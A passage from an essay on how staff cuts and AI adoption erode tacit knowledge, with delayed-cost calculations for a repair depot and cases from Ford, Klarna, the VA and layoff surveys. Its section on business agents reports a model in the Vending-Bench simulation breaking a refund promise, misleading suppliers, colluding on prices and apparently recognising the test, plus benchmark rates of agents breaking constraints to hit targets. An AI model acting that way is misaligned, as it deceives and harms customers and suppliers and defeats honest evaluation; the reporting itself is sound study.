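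Earlier work also continues to produce results. A manufacturer can sell stock that its former employees made, and customers may renew contracts because they were satisfied with last year's service. In a different program, the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, NNSA needed a material that it no longer made and could not produce a substitute, so it recovered the original material from bombs it was dismantling. The Navy kept its old W76 warheads in service by replacing aging parts while it waited for the refurbished ones. Such stock delays the effects of lost know-how until it runs out.

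Finally, the knowledge may concern a problem that has not come up again. If a company loses its only expert in a rare fault, there is no measurable loss until the fault occurs. This delay is the hardest to manage because it has no fixed length, as a calculation for the repair depot shows.

### The depot after the veteran leaves

Suppose that dismissing the veteran technician saves the depot $100,000 a year, and that a rare fault occurs in 20 percent of years. The fault costs $100,000 in parts, delays and compensation if she is there to diagnose it, and $1,000,000 if she is not.

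Her absence therefore adds $900,000 to the cost of a fault. Since a fault occurs in one year out of five, the expected loss is 0.2 × $900,000, or $180,000 a year. Subtracting the $100,000 saved leaves an average net loss of $80,000 a year.

In most years, though, the cut looks like a success. If 100 depots each dismissed such a technician, about 80 would each be $100,000 better off after the first year, and the other 20 would each be $800,000 worse off.

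| Years since the cut | Chance that no rare fault has occurred | Total saving if none has occurred | Average result, with and without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | $100,000 | −$80,000 |
| 3 | 51% | $300,000 | −$240,000 |
| 5 | 33% | $500,000 | −$400,000 |
| 10 | 11% | $1,000,000 | −$800,000 |

Even ten years may not settle the question. A depot with only one fault in ten years has saved $1,000,000 and lost $900,000, so it is still $100,000 ahead. About 38 percent of depots would have one fault or none, and so would have gained from a decision that loses money on average.

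These figures assume that the veteran's knowledge is lost on the day she leaves. Her colleagues might instead start out knowing everything she knew, which is a generous assumption, and forget 4 percent of it a month, a rate borrowed from the L-1011 for illustration. A fault after one year would then cost about $450,000. The cut would be profitable at first even on average, and the expected monthly loss would exceed the monthly saving only after about 20 months. Counting all savings and losses since the cut, the average depot would stay ahead for almost four years. A review after two or three years would therefore show a real gain, but the gain would not last.

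### What an optimizer learns from a yearly review

An optimizer that evaluates the cut by the first year's costs will calculate a gain of $100,000 four times out of five. The veteran's knowledge does affect the depot's costs, but usually not before the optimizer makes its next decision. The theorem on omitted attributes covers a different problem, in which an attribute never affects the score.

That next decision may be another cut. Suppose the depot has three specialists, each of whom handles a different rare fault with the same probability and costs. The optimizer dismisses one at the start of the first year and another after each year without an expensive fault. The chance that it reaches the second dismissal is 80 percent. With two specialists gone, the chance of another year without an expensive fault is 64 percent, so the chance that it dismisses all three before such a fault occurs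 is about 51 percent. The depot is then saving $300,000 a year, but its expected loss is $540,000.

More frequent reviews make the record look even better. A business agent that checks its results every month would see no rare fault in about 98 percent of months. It would collect a lot of data on wages but very little on the faults that determine whether the cut was worthwhile.

A more careful optimizer would allow for faults that had not happened yet, but it could also be misled. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent chance that customers still use the old equipment, in which case the fault occurs in one year out of five, and a 40 percent chance that the fault will never occur again. The expected loss from dismissing the veteran is 60 percent of $180,000, or $108,000, so it keeps her. After one year without a fault, the chance that the old equipment is still in use falls to about 55 percent. The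 expected loss is now $98,000, slightly less than her cost, so it dismisses her. The reasoning is sound, and the decision is right if customers have replaced the old equipment. But if they still use it, there was an 80 percent chance that the first year would pass without a fault anyway.

When a fault does occur, head office may still not connect the size of the bill to the veteran's departure. It sees a bill for $1,000,000 but not the $100,000 bill it would have received if she had stayed, and it may blame the remaining technicians or bad luck. The accounts also understate her value while she is employed. In four years out of five she costs $100,000 and prevents nothing, and in the fifth the $900,000 she saves is not recorded.

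Waiting longer to review the cut helps only if the wait is very long. For a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one fault, head office would have to wait 11 years, by which time few of the people who made the decision may still be there. A company with many similar depots can learn faster. If ten of them make the same cut, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one has a fault in the first year. This works only if head office compares all ten and does not treat an expensive repair at one depot as a local failure.

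### Capability debt

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, applies similar reasoning to companies that replace staff with AI. He says a company takes on a hidden *capability debt* when it keeps up its visible output by weakening the skills, review and training it will need later. In the first of two stages he describes, masking, managers see plausible output from an AI system and conclude that it has replaced the ability of the people who used to do the work. In the second, erosion, the company acts on that belief by hiring less and training fewer people, and the ability itself declines.

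Rohde's explanation for the delay is similar to the one in the depot example. The gains from replacing staff are immediate and easy to count, while the losses come later, are spread out and are hard to trace to any one decision. Rohde also describes a cause that is not in the depot example, which is that a company that stops hiring juniors still has its experienced staff. It may therefore notice no shortage for years, until those people leave and nobody has learned enough to replace them.

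Rohde describes his paper as a conceptual synthesis. It offers no new evidence that this is happening, and he says it does not measure how far companies have replaced workers. He draws on studies of AI-written code and the labor market, not on studies that followed companies from a staff cut to a later failure. His main field evidence from software is a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers, but today's tools are far more capable. He gives a closer parallel in US government agencies that still depend on programs in old languages such as COBOL. GAO found that a shortage of people who understand these languages puts the agencies' work at risk and makes the systems more expensive to replace. That shortage developed without AI, so it supports his account of delayed loss but not his claim that AI is causing one.

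The word "debt" is also only partly apt, because a borrower knows how much he owes and when he has to pay. The depot may owe $900,000 next month, or nothing if customers have replaced their old equipment. It is more like a homeowner who has canceled his fire insurance, who saves the premium every year and has no loss to record unless there is a fire. The depot's accounts include the $100,000 saving but not the probability of a fault. If head office knew that probability, it could charge $180,000 a year against the saving from the start, and the accounts would show a loss of $80,000 in the first year.

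## Staff cuts made because of AI, and cuts chosen by AI

People at head office decided to dismiss the repair depot's veteran after reading a dashboard. AI can play a part in such a decision in several ways. Executives may cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work. They may use software to score jobs or contracts for removal, then act on the resulting list. Or they may give a business AI agent a target and let it decide whether to cut anyone.

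In each case, it matters who is optimizing and what that optimizer can find out. An executive can ask technicians which colleagues they rely on. A scoring program has only the text or figures its designers supply. A business AI agent might be able to ask, but its target may give it no reason to. Most of the evidence concerns executives.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford told reporters that it had added about 350 experienced engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards," after its automated quality tools fell short. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted it was a mistake to believe that AI would deliver a high-quality product just by "ingesting the design requirements that we had," as Rosenholtz reports in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*.

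Design requirements are written knowledge. An engineer who has worked on several generations of a car may also know which requirement suppliers tend to misread, or which connection came loose on an earlier model. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality wrong* (2026), Poon said experienced workers had left before they could pass such knowledge on to the new systems. The tools then amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws.

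By Ford's account, only some of the 350 engineers described in headlines as rehired were returning employees. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford took them on over three years and that they included both former employees and people from suppliers. In a statement that Rosenholtz reproduces, Ford says it added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" and does not mention rehiring. The 350 therefore also included existing employees who were promoted and people who had never worked at Ford.

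It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the original departures. Poon was vague about why the veterans left. The Next Web notes that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but carmakers across Detroit have been cutting office staff, and not only because of AI. The case is good evidence that Ford found written requirements and AI a poor substitute for experience, but weaker evidence that it dismissed experienced people because it expected AI to replace them.

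The specialists now run mandatory weekly design reviews to look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory. They also train junior engineers and rework the data and AI tools that had disappointed the company.

Ford did not conclude that the AI was useless. Rogelberg describes a system that uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator to a fault before the component moves on. Ford runs it in 33 plants. The company has also added more than 100,000 automated software tests. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI had been important to the quality gains and was powerful in combination with the staff's expertise, as Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*

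Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in the research firm JD Power's 2026 survey, which counts the problems owners report in their first 90 days. But by late June, it had issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Both can be true because the survey covers new cars and many recalls concern older designs. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, called warranty and recall costs a lagging measure and would not predict when the number of recalls would start to fall.

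Nobody can tell from the ranking how much the veterans contributed, because Ford had made other changes that could also have reduced the number of faults. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one leader, and it later set up a 40-person software quality team.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI customer service assistant in 2024. Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000. In May 2025 he said the strategy had gone too far and began recruiting human agents again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was lower quality. Klarna had relied on a proxy objective that gave too little weight to quality, which it also valued.

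Accounts differ on how much quality fell. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off representatives with institutional knowledge. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after it introduced the assistant, and later said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with a human agent.

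Siemiatkowski has since said that nobody lost a job. According to CX Foundation (2026), he said Klarna had used fewer outsourced agents and left vacancies unfilled. Even if he is right, Klarna could have lost knowledge. An outsourced agent can learn a company's awkward cases as well as an employee can, and someone who resigns takes as much knowledge with them as someone who is dismissed.

Klarna kept the assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year. Siemiatkowski credited it with saving $60 million. Spending on customer service and operations still rose 19 percent in the third quarter, from $42 million to $50 million, while revenue rose 26 percent. Leggett thought many of Klarna's customers asked simple, repetitive questions that suited AI, and that people would handle the complicated ones.

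The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal of its job cuts seems to have had little to do with knowledge. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a "voice bot," an automated call-handling system. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads and their union took the case to a tribunal, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

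The following month, the bank apologized and told employees they could keep their jobs. A spokesperson quoted in Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* said the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations." The main dispute was over how much work there was, so the bank would have faced the same problem however long the 45 employees had worked there.

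### What the surveys asked

Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how often companies reverse cuts, and companies do not always announce it when they do. Several firms published relevant surveys in 2026, but all of them sell services that a company might buy if it regretted a cut or feared making a bad one.

The most detailed survey is Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), conducted in February among 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. More than three quarters said their organization had laid people off because of AI or similar technology. Careerminds sells career support for dismissed workers and software for planning staff changes.

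| Subject | Answers in the Careerminds survey |
|---|---|
| Doing it again | 8.4% would change nothing; 50.3% would make selective changes; 41.2% would definitely approach it differently |
| Whether automation replaced the jobs | 21.4% fully, without operational problems; 66.1% some jobs but not all; 12.3% said the cuts caused more problems than they solved |
| The cost of bringing jobs back | 30.9% spent more than the cuts had saved; 42.4% broke even; 26.7% still came out ahead |

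Of the HR leaders, 58.7 percent would repeat their layoffs unchanged or make only selective changes, such as cutting different roles, although Careerminds emphasizes that nine in ten would rethink them. Most therefore seem willing to make cuts again. This is an inference, because the answers concern how to carry out layoffs, not whether to have them. Someone who would "definitely" act differently might cut fewer people, or none.

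The survey is also misleading about cost. According to one heading, 75 percent of organizations found that the cuts cost more than they saved, but the share in the figures beneath it is 30.9 percent. The heading is nearly right only if the 75 percent includes companies that broke even.

About 68 percent of companies in the survey had brought back at least a quarter of the jobs they cut, and about half had done so within six months. A company that restores a job after six months has saved at most half a year's pay on it. The lowest of the German estimates of replacement cost, based on sudden deaths, was 65 percent of a year's pay, so it is not surprising that few companies saved money overall. The comparison is rough because a returning employee should become useful sooner than a new one.

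Workers replaced by AI may want more money to return. SHL, a company that develops employment tests, polled more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Britain. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, reports that 51 percent of workers who had been replaced by AI would want a substantial raise before going back, and 42 percent would want guarantees about job security. The poll does not show how often companies rehire.

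The staffing company Robert Half, which earns money when employers hire, surveyed more than 2,000 hiring managers. Its *The AI hiring paradox* states that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. Elsewhere, Robert Half gives the figure as 3 in 10 of those who had eliminated positions. If half of 2,000 employers had cut jobs, 600 would have restored positions by the first measure and 300 by the second.

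The narrower version is more likely to be right, because it matches the company's Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 34 percent of the managers who had eliminated positions after adopting AI had restored them or created very similar ones. If so, most employers who cut jobs had not brought them back.

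TechSpot gives the reasons in the larger survey. About 40 percent of managers said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, 38 percent had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35 percent were disappointed by the productivity gains. Institutional knowledge is broader than tacit knowledge because it also includes facts that are written down but that nobody gave to the AI.

Surveys of companies that cut jobs can also make such cuts look more common than they are. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner asked 321 heads of customer service about their use of AI, and only 20 percent had reduced their staff. Gartner forecasts that by 2029 companies will rehire 30 percent of the employees replaced by AI, and Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. These predictions are not evidence of what has happened so far.

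### Why rehiring does not prove a loss of knowledge

A company may restore a job simply because the new tool does not work well enough. If it replaces ten clerks with software that misreads half its invoices, it will need clerks again, but any competent clerk could do the work. In the Careerminds survey, the most common complaint, reported by 54.6 percent, was that the technology needed more human oversight than expected. A smaller share, 32.9 percent, said they had lost critical skills and expertise, some of which may have been standard professional skills that the company could hire elsewhere.

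A restored job may also go to someone new. TechSpot reports that Forrester expects most companies to use the opportunity to hire cheaper workers abroad. Counts of restored jobs include such recruits, who restore the company's capacity to do the work but do not bring back whatever their predecessors knew.

Many companies hire and fire at the same time for their own reasons. In a Resume.org survey described by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 92 percent of companies planned to hire in 2026 and 55 percent intended to reduce headcount. Maria Colacurcio, who runs the software company Syndio, gives an example in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (2026). Syndio dismissed a labor economist in May. Several people whom Colacurcio had expected to keep then resigned, so the company opened new positions, and the economist applied for one and returned in August. She came to value experience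 more highly as a result, but the immediate reason for rehiring him was the unexpected resignations.

A company may also give the wrong reason for the original cut. Employers cited AI for more than 120,000 US job cuts in 2026, about 21 percent of the total, according to figures Tilo quotes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A company that blames AI for a cut it made because of weak sales may rehire when sales improve, and the rehiring would then look like a failure of AI.

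The evidence of lost tacit knowledge would be stronger if a company wanted one particular person back even though equally qualified outsiders were available, or if several well-trained replacements all failed on cases their predecessor had handled. Ford comes closest, since it wanted people who had been through many product cycles. But it was satisfied with some engineers from suppliers, so at least part of the missing knowledge was common to experienced car engineers, not just to Ford's.

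A company that never rehires may still have lost something, since the loss may take years to appear. Most of the reversals in these surveys came within months, which suggests they were responses to problems that showed up right away, such as unanswered calls or errors in routine work.

Some losses of unrecorded work can still become obvious quickly. Betsy Summers, a Forrester analyst, told Bussewitz that companies overlook what employees do beyond their job descriptions, such as holding impromptu meetings and building trust within a team. Other experts pointed out that companies often document bookkeeping and data processing procedures poorly. A company that automates such a job from its written description will leave out the same things that the depot's dashboard does.

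### Software that selects what to cut

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body President Trump created to reduce federal spending, used a language model to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The VA runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the program's code and published its instructions that June.

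Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care, had written the program. It sent the model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to determine whether the contract was "munchable," meaning that the VA could do without it. The model's instructions were to protect direct patient care, flag work several steps removed from it, and consider whether VA employees could do the contracted work themselves.

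Some of the mistakes were elementary. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A model that could read whole documents and extract figures correctly would have avoided these errors, and current models are much better at both.

The model also had to guess whether the VA could take the work over, and better reading would not have solved this problem. The answer depended on the skills and workloads of people the text did not mention. The opening pages of a contract describe what a supplier has agreed to deliver. They do not show whether anyone at the VA still knows how to do the work, or which of the supplier's technicians hospital staff call when a machine malfunctions.

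The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA may have had other reasons for some of these cancellations, and Lavingia said he would not recommend that anyone simply act on the program's output. Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer knows something the file leaves out. Checking 2,000 contracts at 15 minutes each takes 500 hours, which is only enough time to read the text the model was given, not to call the hospitals.

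A list of achievements has similar gaps. In February 2025 federal employees received an email asking them to list about five things they had done the previous week. NBC News reported that DOGE planned to have a language model read the replies to help judge whether jobs were necessary. Elon Musk, who was leading DOGE's work, disputed this and described the email as a check that employees were responding at all. At the depot, the veteran's colleagues would probably list the results of her advice as their own achievements, just as the dashboard credits those results to them.

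Software that selects employees for layoffs can also favor experience. Wired reported the same month that DOGE engineers had been editing AutoRIF, an older Defense Department program that helps agencies carry out layoffs. Federal rules rank employees in a layoff by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance ratings, so if two employees are otherwise equal, the one who has served longer stays.

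Length of service is only a rough guide to what an employee knows. The Illinois schools lost a tenth of their teachers without any fall in test scores, which suggests as much. The federal rules also allow some employees whose jobs are cut to take the jobs of others with lower standing. An agency may then keep a long-serving employee but move her to work she does not know, as happened to aircraft workers at Lockheed.

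The documented harm in the VA case is misread contracts and doubtful choices about which to cancel. The case shows how such a tool can overlook tacit knowledge, but ProPublica did not measure what the VA or its suppliers knew before the cancellations or how much of that knowledge was lost.

### Business agents with a target

The best-known trial of an AI agent running a real business is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude manage a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude's task was to make a profit. It chose products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work.

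In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the agent ran the shop for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let employees talk it into discounts. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. The agent neglected its target to please customers, which is almost the opposite of what an optimizer does when it sacrifices everything its score leaves out.

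The second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer versions of Claude, and the business mostly stopped losing money. A second agent that acted as the shop's chief executive was of limited use, partly because it approved too many generous requests. Procedures helped more, such as requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Anthropic compared these procedures to institutional memory because they preserve the lessons of earlier mistakes. The shop gained this memory in written form during the trial, and people supplied much of it.

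Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent operates a vending machine business for a year. In the second version, the agent starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize that balance. It finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time.

Some of its methods would have worried a real owner. It promised a customer a refund and then did not pay it. It misled suppliers to get better prices, and in a version with several competing agents it arranged with rivals to keep prices up. The score counted cash but not honesty, so the agent could raise its score by being dishonest. The theorem on omitted attributes predicts this pattern, although the agent had not pushed it to the limit. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had identified its setting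 as a simulation, so it might have treated real customers better.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of business targets more widely in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (December 2025). They gave 12 models 40 simulated tasks, each with a performance target and an ethical, legal or safety constraint that conflicted with it. In one version of each task the agent was explicitly told to reach the target, while in the other it was only under pressure to do so. The rate at which models broke the constraints ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 percent, and was between 30 and 50 percent for nine of the 12.

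The wide range matters more than the average because it shows that agents under the same pressure behaved very differently. A target alone therefore does not determine what an agent will sacrifice. Training also matters, as Wang and Huang's model of partly absorbed values would suggest. Developers have since released stronger models, so these percentages should not be read as rates for current ones.

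None of these tests shows an agent destroying an organization's tacit knowledge on its own. The shop and the vending machine business had no long-serving staff for the agent to dismiss. Li and colleagues counted breaches of constraints, not losses of know-how, and an agent could pass all their tasks and still dismiss a veteran technician, because doing so would usually break no rule.

A direct test would need simulated employees who know things that are missing from the agent's data. Researchers could build two versions of the depot with identical dashboards, one in which customers still use the old equipment and one in which they have replaced it. They would tell the agent to reduce the cost per repair and let it question the staff before it cut anyone. If it dismissed the veteran equally often in both versions, it would be acting on the dashboard alone. The simulation would also have to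 run for several years after the cut, because rare faults don't occur in most years.

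## Whether AI can take over the knowledge before people leave

If an AI system could learn what the repair depot's veteran knows, the company could dismiss her with little loss and copy the system to its other depots. This is a serious objection to the worry about staff cuts, and evidence from customer support gives it some backing.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed about 5,000 support agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. With the assistant, agents solved 14 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced agents solved 34 percent more, according to the figures that Catrinescu (2026) cites in *The Capability Transfer*. Companies often build such assistants from recordings of their best performers, as Cullen, Li and Li (2025) explain in *Labor as Capital*, so the least experienced agents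 probably gained because the tool passed on some of the best agents' methods. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did not test whether the assistant would stay useful if the company dismissed its best agents.

### Why a trained model can hold more than a manual

A trained model can capture knowledge that nobody has managed to write down in a manual, because nobody has to state the rule it learns. Suppose the veteran listens to several hundred recordings of bearings and marks which bearings will soon fail. A model trained on her answers may learn to recognize the sound even though she cannot describe it.

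Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, call this *tacit machine knowledge*. Like the human kind, it is hard to put into words, but a company can copy it as easily as any other software. (Chatterji is chief economist of OpenAI, which sells AI models, though OpenAI did not support the work.) Their example is NotCo, a food company whose AI system, Giuseppe, proposes plant-based recipes. Giuseppe helped NotCo find that pineapple and cabbage could be used in a milk substitute, and NotCo now offers the system to other manufacturers.

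A tool could make dismissing the veteran profitable even if it prevented less of the loss than she does. In the earlier example, she costs $100,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of $180,000. If the tool prevented 44 percent of that loss, or about $80,000, the remaining $100,000 would equal the savings from dismissing her. If it prevented more, the cut would be profitable, before counting the cost of the tool.

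An AI system may not need to learn from her, because a model with a good grasp of engineering might diagnose some rare faults from sensor readings alone. Catrinescu therefore separates tacit work that is common to many firms from work that depends on a firm's own clients, old systems and past decisions. An AI supplier's model can learn the common work regardless of what any one firm does, but it cannot use general engineering knowledge to work out what one customer agreed to in 2019.

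AI can also help a company build new knowledge. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI investment to organization capital, the firm-specific knowledge that employees build up by doing the work. The gains came from jobs requiring AI skills, so the finding supports investing in AI alongside skilled employees more than it supports replacing them.

### How companies capture what experts know

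Companies often start capturing knowledge from records they already keep for other reasons. Call centers record conversations, and office software can record each click as an employee fills in a form. Cullen and colleagues describe how developers label the transcripts, for instance by how long a call took and whether a top performer handled it. The developers then use the labeled examples to fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on one company's work.

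Experts add more when they correct the AI's drafts, because a correction shows where their judgment differs from the model's. At NotCo, chefs and food scientists tasted the recipes produced by its AI, Giuseppe, and fed their verdicts back into it. By 2021 more than 20 of them were testing over 100 recipes a month. For an ordinary office, Catrinescu suggests checking whether the company keeps its senior staff's corrections, logs what they approve and reject, and records what they changed before letting an AI agent act. Catrinescu believes, from experience rather than a survey, that most firms in 2026 throw this information away by default.

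Agent memory captures knowledge as people work. In Hivemind, Sundaresan's design, one employee's assistant stores the reasoning behind a solution. Three months later, a colleague with the same problem can get that reasoning through her own assistant without interrupting anyone. Sundaresan says the system stores only "residues" of tacit knowledge, and only of the relational kind. The prototype shows that the design can work technically, but nobody has measured how much it helps a company.

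A company can also write *skill files*, packages of instructions that an AI agent loads when it needs them. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how a company can write down what its engineers know, compress it because a model can handle only so much text at once, and supply it to the agent at the right moment. Each file covers the procedure, the tools, the constraints and a way to check the result.

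Yahoo, where Bakal works, has deployed 87 of these skills. In a survey, 67 of its engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, though self-reported savings are weaker evidence than measured output. Bakal also cites conflicting studies of simpler instruction files. In one, the files cut the time agents took by 28 percent, while in another they lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20 percent. Bakal draws on Polanyi rather than Collins, but the examples of deployment procedures, reasons for design decisions and team conventions are mostly relational in Collins's terms.

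Written records omit what everyone at a company takes for granted. NotCo's AI, Giuseppe, once proposed a milk recipe containing dill, and the milk came out green. Its data covered ingredients and chemistry but not the fact that milk shouldn't be green. Chatterji and colleagues use this example to show how a machine can take in everything an organization has written and still miss the obvious. NotCo caught the mistake because people made the recipe and looked at the result.

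Rare events are also hard for a model to learn, because it needs examples. If a fault occurs once every five years at each depot, one depot would need 50 years to record ten cases. A company with 20 depots would need two and a half years, provided they all kept compatible records. It could shorten the wait by asking veteran staff about old cases or by deliberately breaking some equipment.

### What workers hold back

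All these methods work better when the expert cooperates. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources would let AI reuse their expertise. Each completed a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating a discount larger than they had authority to approve, and explained their decision to two simulated coworkers. A language model turned this material into a draft skill, which the participant could correct.

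The researchers then asked 31 participants whether other professionals could reuse the material, and 30 agreed (96.8 percent). They asked the other 30 participants about reuse by AI systems, and 23 agreed (76.7 percent). The gap is probably not due to chance, but the sample is too small to estimate its size precisely. The study found no statistically significant difference between the groups in which types of material people released. The AI group expected to lose more influence and control over their expertise than the other group did, and some worried about being replaced. Most still agreed, but people who expected to lose their jobs might answer differently.

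Cullen and colleagues examined that fear more directly in an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans. Everyone watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only one group learned that employers can train it on data from monitoring their staff. That group was less willing to document its work or record a demonstration of it. Among participants with useful information in private messages or AI prompts, those who saw the warning were about 6 percent less willing to share any of it. These are survey answers and the effect is modest, but the participants had only watched a short video, and none had just heard about a layoff.

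Cullen and colleagues also modeled why withholding knowledge is rational. In the first period, a worker decides how much of her knowledge to reveal, and the firm trains an AI system on it. In the second, she and the firm negotiate her pay. The more she revealed, the more the firm can produce without her, so the less it has to offer her. She therefore holds some knowledge back, which lowers output now and makes the AI worse later. Under some conditions, the firm is worse off than if the AI had never existed, and it would gain by promising not to train on its workers' data.

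If each worker owned her data, she would have no reason to withhold it, but in the model ownership may not protect her pay. If two technicians have similar knowledge, the company can buy the data from one and use it to bargain with the other. Cullen and colleagues find that both sides can gain if the workers own the data collectively. Their draft is preliminary, and the model ignores disagreements among the workers. A registered trial, *Creating AI Coworkers*, is testing a different remedy, giving employees who train an AI coworker incentives tied to its performance.

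Monitoring alone doesn't always discourage employees from sharing knowledge. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers in which close supervision reduced sharing, but also a 2026 study that linked monitoring to more sharing when the monitoring was meant to develop employees. An employer that asks for knowledge as part of training will probably get more than one that asks after announcing staff cuts.

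### The Augmentation Trap

Experts who cooperate fully may still know less by the time the company wants their knowledge, because work they hand to AI is work they no longer practice. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this as a choice about how heavily a worker should use AI. The worker's output at any moment is

(1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u.

Here *u* is the intensity of AI use, from 0 for none to 1 for complete delegation, and *S* is the worker's skill. The first part of the formula is the work she does herself, and the second is what she produces with the tool. In the second part, α is the tool's contribution regardless of her skill, β is how strongly its usefulness depends on her skill, and γ reduces the benefit of each further increase in delegation.

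Her skill changes over time at the rate

κ × [S̄ × (1 − u) − S].

S̄ is the skill she would reach with full practice, and κ is how quickly she learns and forgets. If she delegates a quarter of her work, her skill moves toward three quarters of S̄. δ is how heavily the decision-maker discounts the future. Caosun and Aral use 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years and 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career.

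The first two rows of the table give their illustrative results for α = 0.8, β = 1.3, κ = 0.3 and S̄ = 1. The other rows come from their equations with the same values, γ = 1 and a worker who starts at full skill.

| | Manager with a three-year horizon | Worker with a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in the long run | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Skill in the long run (1 before adoption) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
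| Output just after adoption (1 before) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| Time until output falls below 1 | about 4.7 years | about 7.8 years |
| Output in the long run | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Output jumps at first because the worker has the tool and still has all her skill, then declines as her skill fades. The manager sees only a gain because he leaves before output falls below its old level. Even a decision-maker who foresees the whole decline will adopt the tool if he values the early gains more than the later losses. The worker would also accept this trade-off, but would use the tool about half as much.

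Caosun and Aral call the result an *augmentation trap* only if the worker is worse off over her whole career than she would have been without AI. On these numbers she narrowly avoids it, because at her own discount rate the early gains leave her less than 1 percent ahead. An organization that cares equally about all future years would fall into it, because it would compare only the long-run levels, which are 0.94 with AI and 1 without. A company may therefore fall into the trap under a series of managers who each leave with good results.

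The harm depends on how good the tool is. If AI working alone produces more than the worker could at her best (α − γ > S̄ in the model), full automation is better even though her skill disappears. Caosun and Aral give data entry and templated letters as examples. They hold α fixed, but AI is improving quickly, so more tasks will meet this condition, and the company need not worry about losing skill on them.

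In the model, when the tool mostly substitutes for skill (β below 1), a team can also divide into workers who lose their skill and workers who keep it. A beginner gains the most from the tool, so she uses it heavily, stops learning and comes to rely on it even more, while an expert gains little from it and keeps her skill by practicing. In one example, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, and those who start above that threshold reach 5. A slightly more impatient manager raises the threshold, which can put a promising junior employee among those who lose their skill.

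### How fast skill fades in practice

The most striking field evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. They compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. Catrinescu reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

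The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners failing to learn. But the study was observational, covering 1,443 examinations, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors' detection rate would recover once they learned of growths they had missed.

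A randomized trial with nearly a thousand high school students suggests that the effect of AI on learning depends on how the tool is designed. Bastani and colleagues (2025), also reported by Catrinescu, found that students with unrestricted AI did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version that withheld solutions and prompted students to work for themselves raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not lower exam scores.

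Earlier tools give less reason for concern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students with a calculator still decide what to calculate, and an AI system can take over that decision too.

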